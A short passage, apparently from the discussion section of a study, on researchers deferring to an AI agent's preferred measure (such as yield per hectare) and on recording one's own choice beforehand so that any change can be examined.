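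Outside an experiment, an agent's preference for one measure would come from its training and would probably be similar for everyone who uses the same model. If ten teams asked it how to measure farm productivity, they might all choose yield per hectare, and a reader would mistake their agreement for independent support. A team could write down its own choice of measure and its reasons before asking the agent. This would not prevent deference, since the participants who had stated a preference still switched most of the time when the agent disagreed, but the team would have a record of what it changed and could ask why.
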